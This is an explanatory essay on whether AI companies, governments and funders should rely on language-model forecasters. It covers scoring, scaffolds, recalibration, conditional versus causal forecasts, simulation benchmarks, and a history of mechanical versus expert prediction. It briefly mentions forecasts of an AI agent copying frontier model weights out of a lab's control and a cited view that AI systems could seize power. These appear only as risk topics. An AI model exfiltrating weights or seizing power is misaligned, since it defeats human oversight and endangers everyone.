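# When strategic decisions about AI should rely on automated language-model forecasters

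## What language-model forecasters are and what they are proposed for

A language-model forecaster is a program that takes a question about the future, gathers information and returns a probability. One or more language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do the research and reasoning. For example, a user might ask whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates before next July. Some minutes later, the program might return a probability of 60%, with a written rationale and a list of sources. In 2026, the best of these systems caught up with top human forecasters on short-term questions. Several writers now want AI companies, governments and charitable funders to consult such systems before making decisions about AI.

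### Scoring a probability

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, begins his account in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed how deeply eminent analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war. Their vocabulary made it hard to find out who was right. An expert who uses vague terms never has to admit a mistake. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports a panel at which Tetlock pointed out that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

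Tetlock's research relied on tournaments in which people gave probability estimates on questions that would later have a definite answer. A small group, known as superforecasters, turned out to be exceptionally accurate. In Tetlock's account, they think in probabilities, change their estimates when new evidence comes in, and commit to a number, all without inside information.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.49. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

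Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect worse scores under this rule. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25, because the occasional large misses add more to the score than the frequent small gains take away.

Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not very useful. Suppose two people forecast the same 20 questions, and eight of the events happen.

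| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 40% on all 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 10% on ten questions | 1 of 10 | 0.15 overall |
| | 70% on the other ten | 7 of 10 | |

Both are calibrated, but Ann only quoted the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen, while Ben could also tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability Tetlock calls resolution. Most good forecasts still start from the base rate. A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were, so comparing forecasters' scores is informative only if they answered the same questions.

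### From question to number

The simplest language-model forecaster is a single prompt that asks a model for a probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) places this at one end of a range and systems that research the open web over many steps near the other end. The two kinds differ in their scaffold, the program around the model that runs searches, splits up the question and combines several answers.

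In July 2026, the writer Scott Alexander published a trial of a scaffolded system in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had offered him the use of its system. Alexander wanted to know whether a project started by some Silicon Valley philanthropists was likely to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Forecasting required a more precise question, so it became whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (separate model runs, each researching part of the question), opened 16 websites and begun looking into whether a standard for cleaning indoor air could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources.

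The rationale listed several requirements for success, all of which had to be met. The first was biological, since more than 200 viruses cause colds and 50 years of vaccine work had failed. The project's schedule left little time for trials and approval before 2040. People might not bother with a daily nasal spray against a mild illness. The US also does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall in cases might be hard to demonstrate. The probability of success drops quickly when several requirements must all be met. In a hypothetical case with three independent requirements, each with a 40% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three is 6.4%.

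Splitting up the question helps the system decide what to search for. It needs to search because a model's built-in knowledge stops at some date before its release. Earlier forecasters typically wrote a few queries at the start and worked with whatever came back. In the AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, the model chooses each query based on earlier results, as a human researcher would. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of that system in enough detail to follow a forecast to the end.

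One run is not enough, because runs on the same question disagree. A run may miss a key article or use the wrong base rate, and some of the variation comes from randomness in the model's output. When runs disagree, their average forecast has a lower squared error than the runs have on average. If two runs give 30% and 70% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09, which average to 0.29, while their mean forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. The same holds if the event does not happen. Alur and colleagues use ten runs, having found that the gains shrink after the first few.

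Systems differ in how they combine the runs. The system in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses three prompts: an outside view (how similar cases usually turn out), an inside view (what is particular to this case) and a contrarian view. It then averages the three answers in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives answers near 0 or 1 more influence than an ordinary average does. For example, estimates of 2%, 5% and 20% have an ordinary mean of 9% and a log-odds mean of about 6%. Another model call criticises the combined estimate, and a final call weighs the criticism and sets the final probability.

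It is unclear whether the different personas help. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, mentions two small experiments with them that found little or no improvement. It has better evidence for putting more work into each question. In a survey of 39 people who had built automated forecasters for a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, the winners' systems made about 28 model calls per question, compared with about 7 for the others. Winners whose systems explicitly calculated base rates also tended to score higher. These are correlations in a small sample, but they fit what Alur and colleagues saw in their system.

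The Bridgewater team also tried having a model read all ten forecasts and write a better one. That did worse than the simple average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The team succeeded by giving a supervising model a narrower task. It lists the points on which the forecasts disagree, searches for facts that would settle them (often a base rate), and proposes a revised probability. The system uses the revision only if the supervisor rates its confidence as high, and otherwise keeps the average.

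Recalibration comes next. Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, perhaps 60% where 85% would be right, and that changing the prompt did little to fix this. They correct it with Platt scaling, which here means multiplying the log-odds of the forecast by a fixed number, about 1.73. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%, 20% becomes 8%, and 50% doesn't change. The correction makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse, so 40% for something that does happen drops to 33%. It also has a large effect on small probabilities, turning 5% into 0.6%. Anyone who relies on a forecast of a rare disaster should find out whether the figure comes from before or after this step.

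Some systems limit how close a forecast can get to 0% or 100%, because one misread question answered with 99.9% confidence can outweigh a season of good scores. FutureSearch's *Forecast*, the documentation for the company's tool, gives the limits for yes-or-no questions as 3% and 97%. These limits are sensible for a tournament but awkward for catastrophic risks, because a one-in-50 chance and a one-in-5,000 chance are both reported as 3%.

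The last step in FutureSearch's system compares the answer with forecasts on related questions. Without this check, the probabilities of rival candidates can add up to more than 100%, or the same question can get a different answer an hour later. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* traces the idea to 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND research institute filled in grids by hand to show how each future event would change the probability of the others.

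A second system, from the company Preseen, gave 8.8%, close to the first system's 7%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is reassuring about the procedure, since a badly broken system would probably have given a quite different number. It is weaker evidence about colds, because all three forecasters could draw on much the same public information and could share the same mistake. Nobody can score the forecasts before 2040.

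### Strategic decisions about AI

An AI company with a finished model has to decide whether to release it or hold it back for more safety work. It also has to decide when to begin slow, expensive security work, such as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. Governments and campaigners choose which law or treaty to back, and funders choose which research groups and campaigns get grants. These decisions are hard to reverse, and each depends on things nobody knows yet, including what other companies and governments will do.

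Forecasters have already worked on questions relevant to some of them. Google DeepMind has used human superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models, according to Astral Codex Ten. FutureSearch's documentation includes a question about when an AI agent will first copy the weights of a near-frontier model out of a laboratory's control. The system's median date was August 2028 with no new law, and October 2029 with a law establishing mandatory incident reporting, a statutory investigator and real-time monitoring of the largest AI runs. Someone arguing for such a law would cite the gap of more than a year. A security team might care more that the system gave a 10% chance of the event happening by some point in 2027, with or without the law.

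Grants are the most developed case. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, FutureSearch forecast the outcomes of 18 AI safety proposals at three levels of funding each. Forecasting all 54 scenarios cost $57. Each forecast gave the probability that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's work. For ControlAI, a campaign group, this meant 250 parliamentarians from the European Parliament or the non-US G7 countries appearing on its public statements. The probability was 39% with no grant from the donor, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million.

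These numbers are less settled than the ones about colds. FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, with the same instructions. For ControlAI with no grant, Claude Code gave 55%, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's system, and it had accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how an AI model was trained, it gave 28%, compared with 11%, and it had found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's system missed. A donor who saw only one of these forecasts could not tell how much the answer depended on the choice of tool.

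### The case for using them

Alexander's main argument is that language-model forecasters are cheaper and faster than human ones. A team of human superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars, sometimes tens of thousands, so only a few institutions use one, and only for a few questions. FutureSearch lists its more thorough setting at $2 to $5 and five to ten minutes per question. At that price, a funder can get a forecast for every applicant, and a policy team can get a new one whenever a draft bill changes.

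The obvious cheap alternative to an automated forecaster is a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Markets cover only the questions that attract bettors, and some bettors profit from gaps between a contract's wording and what everyone took it to mean. An automated forecaster does not bet on the outcome, so users can ask about what they care about, including questions no market could settle. However, the companies that sell the forecasts have interests of their own.

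Alexander also expects people to accept "11%" from a machine, even though they would find it falsely precise from a person. This is a reason to expect wide use of language-model forecasters, but not evidence that their forecasts are accurate, since people would presumably accept a bad number just as readily.

By November 2026 the proposal had become specific to AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) suggests using automated forecasters in AI policy and grantmaking. Politicians are hard to persuade to take forecasts seriously, but AI safety heavily involves rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping movements that put great weight on explicit probabilities and are easy to persuade. The suggestion is conditional on the systems being able to forecast AI progress at all.

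Lukas Finnveden had made a broader case two years earlier in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. "AI for epistemics" means using AI to help people form accurate beliefs. Finnveden thinks most of the risk that AI systems seize power comes from avoidable mistakes, because hardly anyone powerful wants that outcome but many underestimate how likely it is. If people's beliefs about the risk were well calibrated, Finnveden's estimate of it would more than halve. AI companies and governments matter most because they will make the decisions when very powerful AI arrives. Finnveden therefore wants forecasting projects inside AI companies early, but would probably wait to start them in governments until the tools have improved elsewhere.

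Anyone making this argument has to explain why human forecasting, if it is so useful, never caught on in such places. Finnveden guesses that good forecasting habits help, but not enough for a newcomer who has them to outcompete an experienced professional who does not, and that professions change slowly. AI developers, however, already measure their systems with numbers, so scoring forecasts would not require a change of culture. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that, as AI automates more of research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly.

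Some proponents would rather publish the forecasts than sell them as private advice. A company's leaders may never ask a question whose answer could undermine their strategy, but a public forecast reaches them anyway, along with their critics. Forecasters in markets and tournaments earn nothing for explaining their reasoning, whereas the operator of an automated system can use as much computing power as it likes to show how the system reached a number. Such an explanation is probably necessary to persuade someone whose career depends on the opposite view.

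### Advice and deference

The main doubt about all of these proposals is that strategic questions about AI differ from the questions on which forecasters have been tested. Forecasters have long records on matters like who will win the next election. They have much less of a record on events that are decades away, involve a whole society or have no close precedent, and strategic questions about AI often have all three features. Finnveden points out a related problem with training, which is that systems can learn from thousands of short-term questions that resolve within days or months but will have no known outcomes to train on for horizons beyond about a year.

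Many people in the AI safety movement had put money and effort into a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. Alexander asked both systems for the chance of such a treaty. FutureSearch's gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander did not give up on the treaty, reasoning that it fell outside the kinds of questions on which these systems had proved reliable, but admitted that this looked bad for someone who expected other people to be too stubborn to trust the forecasts. Both reactions seem fair, since the exception may well be justified, but someone who thinks of it only after seeing an unwelcome forecast cannot easily tell whether it is.

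Relying on a forecast can mean using it as one input or deferring to it. A person who uses it as one input reads the rationale, checks it against what they know and adjusts their own estimate, perhaps only slightly. A person who defers adopts the system's number even when their own judgment disagrees. There are also levels of authority between these two. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke on the same panel as Tetlock, wants to use forecasts as an input: "I want predictive capability to take me up to the point of decision". After that, she wants a human being to judge and take responsibility. FutureSearch gives similar advice about its own grant forecasts. Its system researches whatever affects the probability of the stated outcome, so it gives little attention to warning signs about an organisation that barely affect that probability. The company therefore recommends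 further checks before anyone awards a grant.

Even someone who fully defers to a forecaster on the probability still has to decide what to do. One person could accept a 1% chance for the treaty and still back it because the harm it might prevent is enormous and the campaign is cheap by comparison. Another could put the chance at 20% and still prefer to spend the money on security research.

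## Turning a decision into a question a forecaster can answer

"Should the government require a licence to train the largest AI models?" is not a forecasting question, because no later event will settle the answer, so nobody can score a forecaster on it. It also mixes beliefs about what a licensing law would do with judgements about which outcomes are worth having. A forecaster can only help with the beliefs, so someone has to work out which probabilities the decision depends on.

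### From options to resolvable questions

The first step is to list the options, each of which must be something the decision-maker can do. A donor can't pass a licensing law, for example, but can give $500,000 to a group that campaigns for one. The effect of that grant is a separate question from the effect of the law. The option of doing nothing also needs to be defined, since a legislature that rejects a bill in March might pass a similar one in June. Even a simple option can leave important details unspecified. According to FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the effect of a donation depends on whether it attracts other funders and whether the donor plans to advise the recipient.

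Forecasters can compare only the options they are given. If nobody lists a law that requires incident reports but no licences, even perfectly accurate forecasts won't show that it was the better choice.

The next step is to list the outcomes that matter. For a licensing law, these might include serious AI incidents, the cost to small companies and the number of developers who move abroad. People tend to leave out outcomes that are hard to count, such as public trust in the regulator. These may matter as much as the others, so it helps to write them down and consider them alongside the forecasts.

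Each outcome then needs a question with a date, a threshold and a source, so that a stranger could settle it later by looking something up. FutureSearch's example of an AI disaster is an event, caused primarily by AI, to which people attribute more than $1 billion in damages. Small ambiguities matter. Astral Codex Ten points out that in the common-cold forecast, halving the number of colds is different from halving the number of people who catch one in a given year.

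A precise threshold also discards information. An incident that causes $900 million in damage doesn't count, and neither does a slow harm that nobody traces to AI. Worse, the wording can favour one option over another. If the licensing law requires companies to report incidents, reports may rise even as actual incidents fall. A question about reported incidents would then make the law look worse because it improved reporting.

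Some outcomes, such as whether countries will manage to restrain dangerous uses of AI, are too distant or too vague to define with a threshold. A nearer event can serve as a proxy, such as whether the US and China will set up a joint working group by the end of 2027 to verify AI safety commitments. A proxy is useful if a forecaster can make an informed prediction about it and if the real outcome is much more likely when the proxy happens. But the proxy can happen without the real outcome. Governments might set up a working group because it is easier than agreeing to any restrictions, and applicants who know that a grant depends on a proxy may aim for the proxy instead of the real outcome.

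### Conditional and causal forecasts

Comparing options requires a forecast for each, but "the probability of an incident if the law passes" has two meanings, which can differ enough to reverse a decision. A conditional forecast is the probability of an incident given that we observe the law pass, written P(incident | law). A causal forecast is the probability of an incident if someone makes the law pass, written P(incident | do(law)).

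Suppose there is a 50% chance of a scandal at an AI company. A scandal makes a licensing law likelier, with an 80% chance of passing compared with 20% otherwise. It is also a sign of careless companies, so incidents are likelier too. Here is what happens in 1,000 possible futures:

| Future | Number | With an incident | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scandal, law | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Scandal, no law | 100 | 40 | 40% |
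| No scandal, law | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| No scandal, no law | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The law passes in 500 futures, and 125 of those have an incident, so the conditional forecast with the law is 25%. Of the 500 futures without the law, 80 have an incident, so the forecast is 16%. The law reduces the risk whether or not there is a scandal. The forecast with the law is higher only because 80% of the futures with the law also have a scandal, compared with 20% of the futures without it. Someone who read the difference between the forecasts as the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law makes incidents about 56% more likely.

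For the causal forecast, the chance of a scandal has to stay at 50% in both cases. With the law, the risk is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. Without it, the risk is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. So the law lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points.

The conditional figures are still correct, and some people should use them. An insurer who has no influence over the law and knows only that it has passed should use 25%, but a legislator deciding how to vote needs the causal figures. If the legislator already knows whether there has been a scandal, only the two matching rows of the table apply.

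The distortion can be large. When FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 about a US legislative pause on training frontier AI models before the end of 2026, the model gave a 62% chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster if the pause passed and 8% if it did not. It put the chance of the pause at only 1.5%. In its rationale, it wrote that such a law would almost certainly follow some great shock. The same shock would account for the damage. FutureSearch considered the answer well reasoned but the question wrong. An official who saw only the 62% and 8% would probably vote against the pause.

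The same caution applies to forecasts produced for policymakers. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, gives conditional forecasts of biological risk from AI in worlds with and without safeguards. Before treating the gap between such forecasts as the benefit of safeguards, a policymaker has to ask what else differs in a world that adopts them. For instance, a government might tighten its rules only after a near miss, and the near miss would itself be a sign of higher risk.

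### Ways of getting a causal forecast

FutureSearch's solution is to use a different type of question for decisions. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, part of the documentation for its tool, tells users to ask for a conditional forecast when they want to know what would happen if the world turned out a certain way. For something they control, such as the size of a grant, they should ask for a "decision forecast". The forecaster is then told to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and let other people react to the decision as they realistically would.

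FutureSearch thinks this works when one specific person makes the decision, supplies the context, decides soon, and cannot easily reverse the decision. If a committee decides, the forecaster reasons about what would make the committee vote that way, so the scandal affects the forecast again. A distant decision raises a similar problem, because the forecaster has to imagine how the world changes before anyone decides. The company has used decision forecasts for grants, which fit the conditions well, but legislation fits them badly, and the company says that it did not fix its pause example. Its evidence so far is that the written reasoning looks right, which is weaker evidence than a scored test.

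Another approach is to build the causal forecast from many conditional ones, as the licensing example does with a single background variable. The forecaster estimates the risk with and without the law in each background situation, then averages each set of estimates using the same weights. Alexander, recounting conversations with the Institute's researchers, says the method extends to ten or more background variables. Ten yes-or-no variables make 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. That is too many forecasts to ask of people, but an AI system can make them at extra cost. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies showing how well it works.

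The method removes only the distortions that someone thought to list, so an overlooked common cause will distort the forecast as much as before. Adding variables indiscriminately can also distort it. If the licensing law works by making companies spend more on safety, then comparing futures with equal safety spending hides the law's benefit. Many of the 1,024 combinations will also have no close precedent, so the forecaster's estimates for them will be guesses.

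A simpler rule is to condition only on the present or on one's own decision. *world modeling the us vs anthropic standoff on claude fable* (2026), written by someone who helps build FutureSearch's forecaster, applied this rule to a real policy dispute. On June 12, 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to take down its model Claude Fable for unclear reasons. The paper listed four possible motives and gave each a probability above 10%. The most likely was political leverage, at less than 50%. FutureSearch's system then forecast what the government and Anthropic would do under each motive, producing 33 critical forecasts in two days.

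Conditioning on the motive avoided most of the causal confusion, because the order had already happened and its motive was a fact, although a hidden one. Much of the work went into reconciling contradictory forecasts from the separate AI agents. The writer did this by hand in long sessions with another AI tool, which risked compounding one system's errors with another's. A superforecaster who looked at the conditional forecasts thought they were very good, but the writer knew of no one who had ever measured the accuracy of such forecasts.

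### How well models handle conditions

Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The researchers still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but expected gradual improvement.

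An older result supports this. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Institute's benchmark, included "combination questions" that paired two events, such as a US recession and a record high for the stock market, and asked for the probability of every combination. These are closely related to conditional questions, since P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). On standard questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best model 0.122. With combination questions included, the gap roughly doubled, with superforecasters at 0.076 and the best model at 0.130. The real gap was probably larger, because the superforecasters never saw the combination questions and the researchers multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were unrelated.

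Those were models from 2024. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, described the updated ForecastBench in October 2025 and listed only ordinary yes-or-no questions. A system can therefore match superforecasters on the updated benchmark without showing that it can handle conditional questions.

Causal forecasts are even harder to test, because a law either passes or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The Institute's researchers avoided this problem by using *Freeciv*, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technology and go to war. The researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on.

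In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tried two such changes in June. One switched a civilization's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models in the main comparison forecast better on average when they knew about the change. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when it knew about the republic, while a meaningless condition made almost no difference. They presented these tests as demonstrations, too small to establish how well models predict effects.

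The larger version, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), came in November. It gave 24 models a text report on each of eight games at turn 60, then continued each game 1,000 times from that point with different random seeds. This approximated the true probability of each event, whereas real-world tests have only one outcome. The score was the squared difference between the forecast and that probability, so a perfect forecaster would get 0.

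The models first forecast an event, then received one true fact about the later play and forecast again. When the fact should have shifted the probability by more than five percentage points, they changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they changed them by the wrong amount so often that the second forecast was, on average, no better than the first. Only 7 of the 24 models improved overall.

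Most of the error, however, seems to come from misjudging how likely the events were to begin with, rather than from misunderstanding the conditions. After learning the fact, the models had an average score of 0.119. A forecaster who knew the event's true overall probability and ignored the fact would have scored much better, at 0.015. The models also had no scaffold and mostly ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, so a full forecasting system might do better.

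The same researchers got more encouraging results from an epidemic simulation. On day 21, between 25% and 90% of a population of 5,000 received a vaccine, and the models forecast new infections up to day 40 or day 60. All 23 models in that comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. But the effect of a vaccine follows from well-known equations, and AI policy looks more like a change of government in *Freeciv*, where the effect depends on how rivals respond.

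A separate team, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), found the same weakness in predicting the size of effects. In *CivWorldBench*, they also edited saved *Freeciv* games and compared them with unedited copies. Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance. The team scored predictions of its size on a scale where a perfect prediction gets 1 and a prediction of no effect gets 0. In the main setting, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08 and nine of the eleven scored below −0.3, so all eleven were less accurate than a prediction of no effect.

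The models overreacted, moving their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which had little or no bearing on the outcome, as for real ones. Shrinking every predicted effect by a fixed factor would not solve this, because some predicted effects were already too small. A manual on the game and extra tools helped one of the models reach +0.13, so the evidence supported better predictions than most models made.

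Anyone who commissions a conditional forecast can run the placebo test by asking about the outcome with the proposed law, without it, and with an irrelevant event in its place, such as a change to the legislature's opening hours. If the irrelevant event moves the forecast by three points, a three-point effect for the law is very weak evidence that the law would matter.

Li and colleagues also let four models advise an AI player. The player did slightly worse with advice from Kimi K3, the model with the best ordinary forecasts, than when it reviewed its own plan. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave more helpful advice and were also better at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect. This is weak evidence because there were only four advisers, but a good record on ordinary questions is not enough reason to trust a system's advice.

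### What the treaty forecasts leave open

Alexander asked two systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. The question, as Alexander words it, has no deadline and leaves open whether a signed but unratified treaty would count and how much slowing would be enough. Some of the gap may come from different assumptions about these points.

Suppose better wording brought both systems to exactly 1%. A funder would still not know whether to pay for work on the treaty, because that depends on how much the work raises the probability and how much a treaty would be worth. If a $10 million campaign raises the probability from 1% to 1.1%, an increase of one in a thousand, it is worth funding if the funder values a treaty at more than $10 billion. If the campaign raises the probability only to 1.01%, the treaty has to be worth more than $100 billion. Neither system estimated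 the increase. Their estimates also presumably reflect the campaigning that was already under way, so they do not show how likely a treaty would be without it.

The starting probability still matters somewhat. Suppose the campaign multiplies the odds of a treaty by 1.1. That adds about 0.1 points to a 1% chance, 0.2 points to a 2.2% chance and 2.4 points to a 50% chance, so a low forecast weakens the case for the campaign. But a forecast of the treaty can't test the assumption that a campaign multiplies the odds in this way.

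Asking a system for the probability with and without the grant, then subtracting, is unlikely to give a reliable estimate of the grant's effect. The difference might be a tenth of a point, while the two systems' forecasts on the same question were 1.2 points apart.

A proxy can help here. Suppose the grant raises the chance of a US–China working group on verification from 10% to 13%, a change a forecaster might be able to detect. Suppose also that a treaty has a 5.5% chance if the group forms and a 0.5% chance if it does not, which gives about 1% overall. The grant then adds 0.15 percentage points (3% × 5 points) to the chance of a treaty. This holds only if the group itself makes a treaty more likely. If the group is just a sign that relations have already improved, the calculation repeats the mistake in the licensing example.

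Estimating the value of a treaty requires separate forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe with and without one, and a judgement about how bad the catastrophe would be. There may also be side benefits, such as methods for checking data centres that could support a weaker agreement. That agreement would count as a failure on a question about the full treaty.

### Choosing what to ask

Some people who advise companies and governments have a more basic objection to forecasting. Someone decides what matters before a forecaster starts work, and that choice can affect the decision more than any probability. When companies were bidding for Warner, prediction markets gave odds on who would win, but a large shareholder such as BlackRock cared more about how the deal would affect the share price and the rest of the industry. In the treaty case, the most valuable insight might be that a narrower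 agreement would achieve most of the benefit, but a system that only answers the question it is given wouldn't suggest one.

Benchmarks do little to address this, since they supply the questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the company's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, often with little data. Some of ForecastBench's market questions are like that, but others are about topics such as commodity prices on a given date. The difference is real, though Good Judgment has an interest in pointing it out because it sells human forecasts.

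One reply is that forecasters can also help find the questions. The Institute's *Conditional Trees*, announced in August 2024 with AI risk as its case study, is a method for this. Researchers start with a large question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and ask experts which nearer-term events would most change the experts' answers. They then score each event by how informative it would be.

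A simple version of the score is the average distance the estimate would move. Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One possible event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 46%, while its absence would lower it to 6%. The expected movement is 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.2 points. Another event has a 50% chance and would move the estimate to either 11% or 9%, for an expected movement of one point. The first event is much more worth forecasting and watching for, even though it probably won't happen. A decision-maker would also want to know whether any of the available options affects that event.

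Doing this with experts is slow, but language models can help. An automated system has written 1,499 questions about real events, and an estimated 96% of them are verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than for human-written questions on Metaculus. In a smaller experiment, a researcher wrote twelve broad questions about AI strategy, including whether AI would lead to an extreme concentration of wealth and power. Models broke these into narrower questions and then into ones that a forecaster could answer, including the one about the US–China working group. The researcher kept only the three most promising questions for each topic, and one of those still had a deadline that was probably too early.

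This answers part of the objection. Models can now produce more candidate questions than anyone has time to read, at low cost, including some the decision-maker had missed. But a person wrote the twelve broad questions and picked the best of the results. A funder who cares about the treaty only as a way to gain time for safety research would have started from a different list, and a forecaster's output would not show which list was right.

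## When mechanical prediction beats expert judgment

Once a question is precise enough to score, an expert can weigh the evidence in their head to estimate a probability, or a clerk can calculate one with a fixed formula. Researchers have compared these two methods for about a century, and the formula has usually done at least as well. This record supports automated forecasts about AI only if the questions resemble those in the studies and a language model behaves like a fixed formula.

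### From parole boards to political experts

The earliest comparison of mechanical prediction with expert judgment that the psychologist Paul Meehl could find was about parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as a prisoner's age, offence and work history, and gave each man a point for every favourable one. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

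Burgess also had the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, compared with 86% for the points. When they expected a violation, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%, the same as the points. The second psychiatrist was therefore nearly as accurate as the points, but both psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the points gave a prediction for every man.

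Meehl discussed about a dozen more studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that statistical rules were seldom worse than clinicians and often much better. He compared only how well the two methods combined evidence. Both had to have the same information, though a clinician could supply some of it, for instance by rating a patient's facial expression. The question also had to have only a few possible answers, as when predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

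In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg compared clinical psychologists with formulas fitted to their own predictions. Twenty-nine psychologists had used 861 patients' scores on a personality questionnaire to predict whether each patient would be diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear formula, which is a weighted sum of the scores, to each psychologist's predictions. He didn't use the real diagnoses to fit it, so the formula reflected only how that psychologist weighed the scores. For 26 of the 29 psychologists, the formula still predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did.

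Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then tried formulas whose weights were random, except that each factor counted in the right direction, and formulas with equal weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a formula "improper" if its weights were not chosen to fit the outcomes as well as possible. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies Dawes summarised, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no relationship.

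| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

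Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better. So the judges knew which factors mattered and in which direction, but their sense of how much each mattered added little. Weights fitted to outcomes clearly beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases for 11 scores. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per factor. With fewer, they reflect too much of the chance variation in the sample.

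Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The judges in the two studies of grades were graduate students, and the 0.19 for the admissions committee comes from only 23 students. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and formulas fitted to their judgments were right 72% of the time, while predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled some of the financial data, most of the fitted formulas beat their officers, so the result depended on how the analyst prepared the numbers.

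### An equal-weight rule

One of Dawes's examples is a choice between two applicants to a graduate school. One has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make grades almost irrelevant, because test scores vary by hundreds of points and grades by less than one. The rule therefore puts both on a common scale by subtracting the average for all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, which describes how widely the scores spread. Suppose that test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

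| Applicant | Test score | Grades | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
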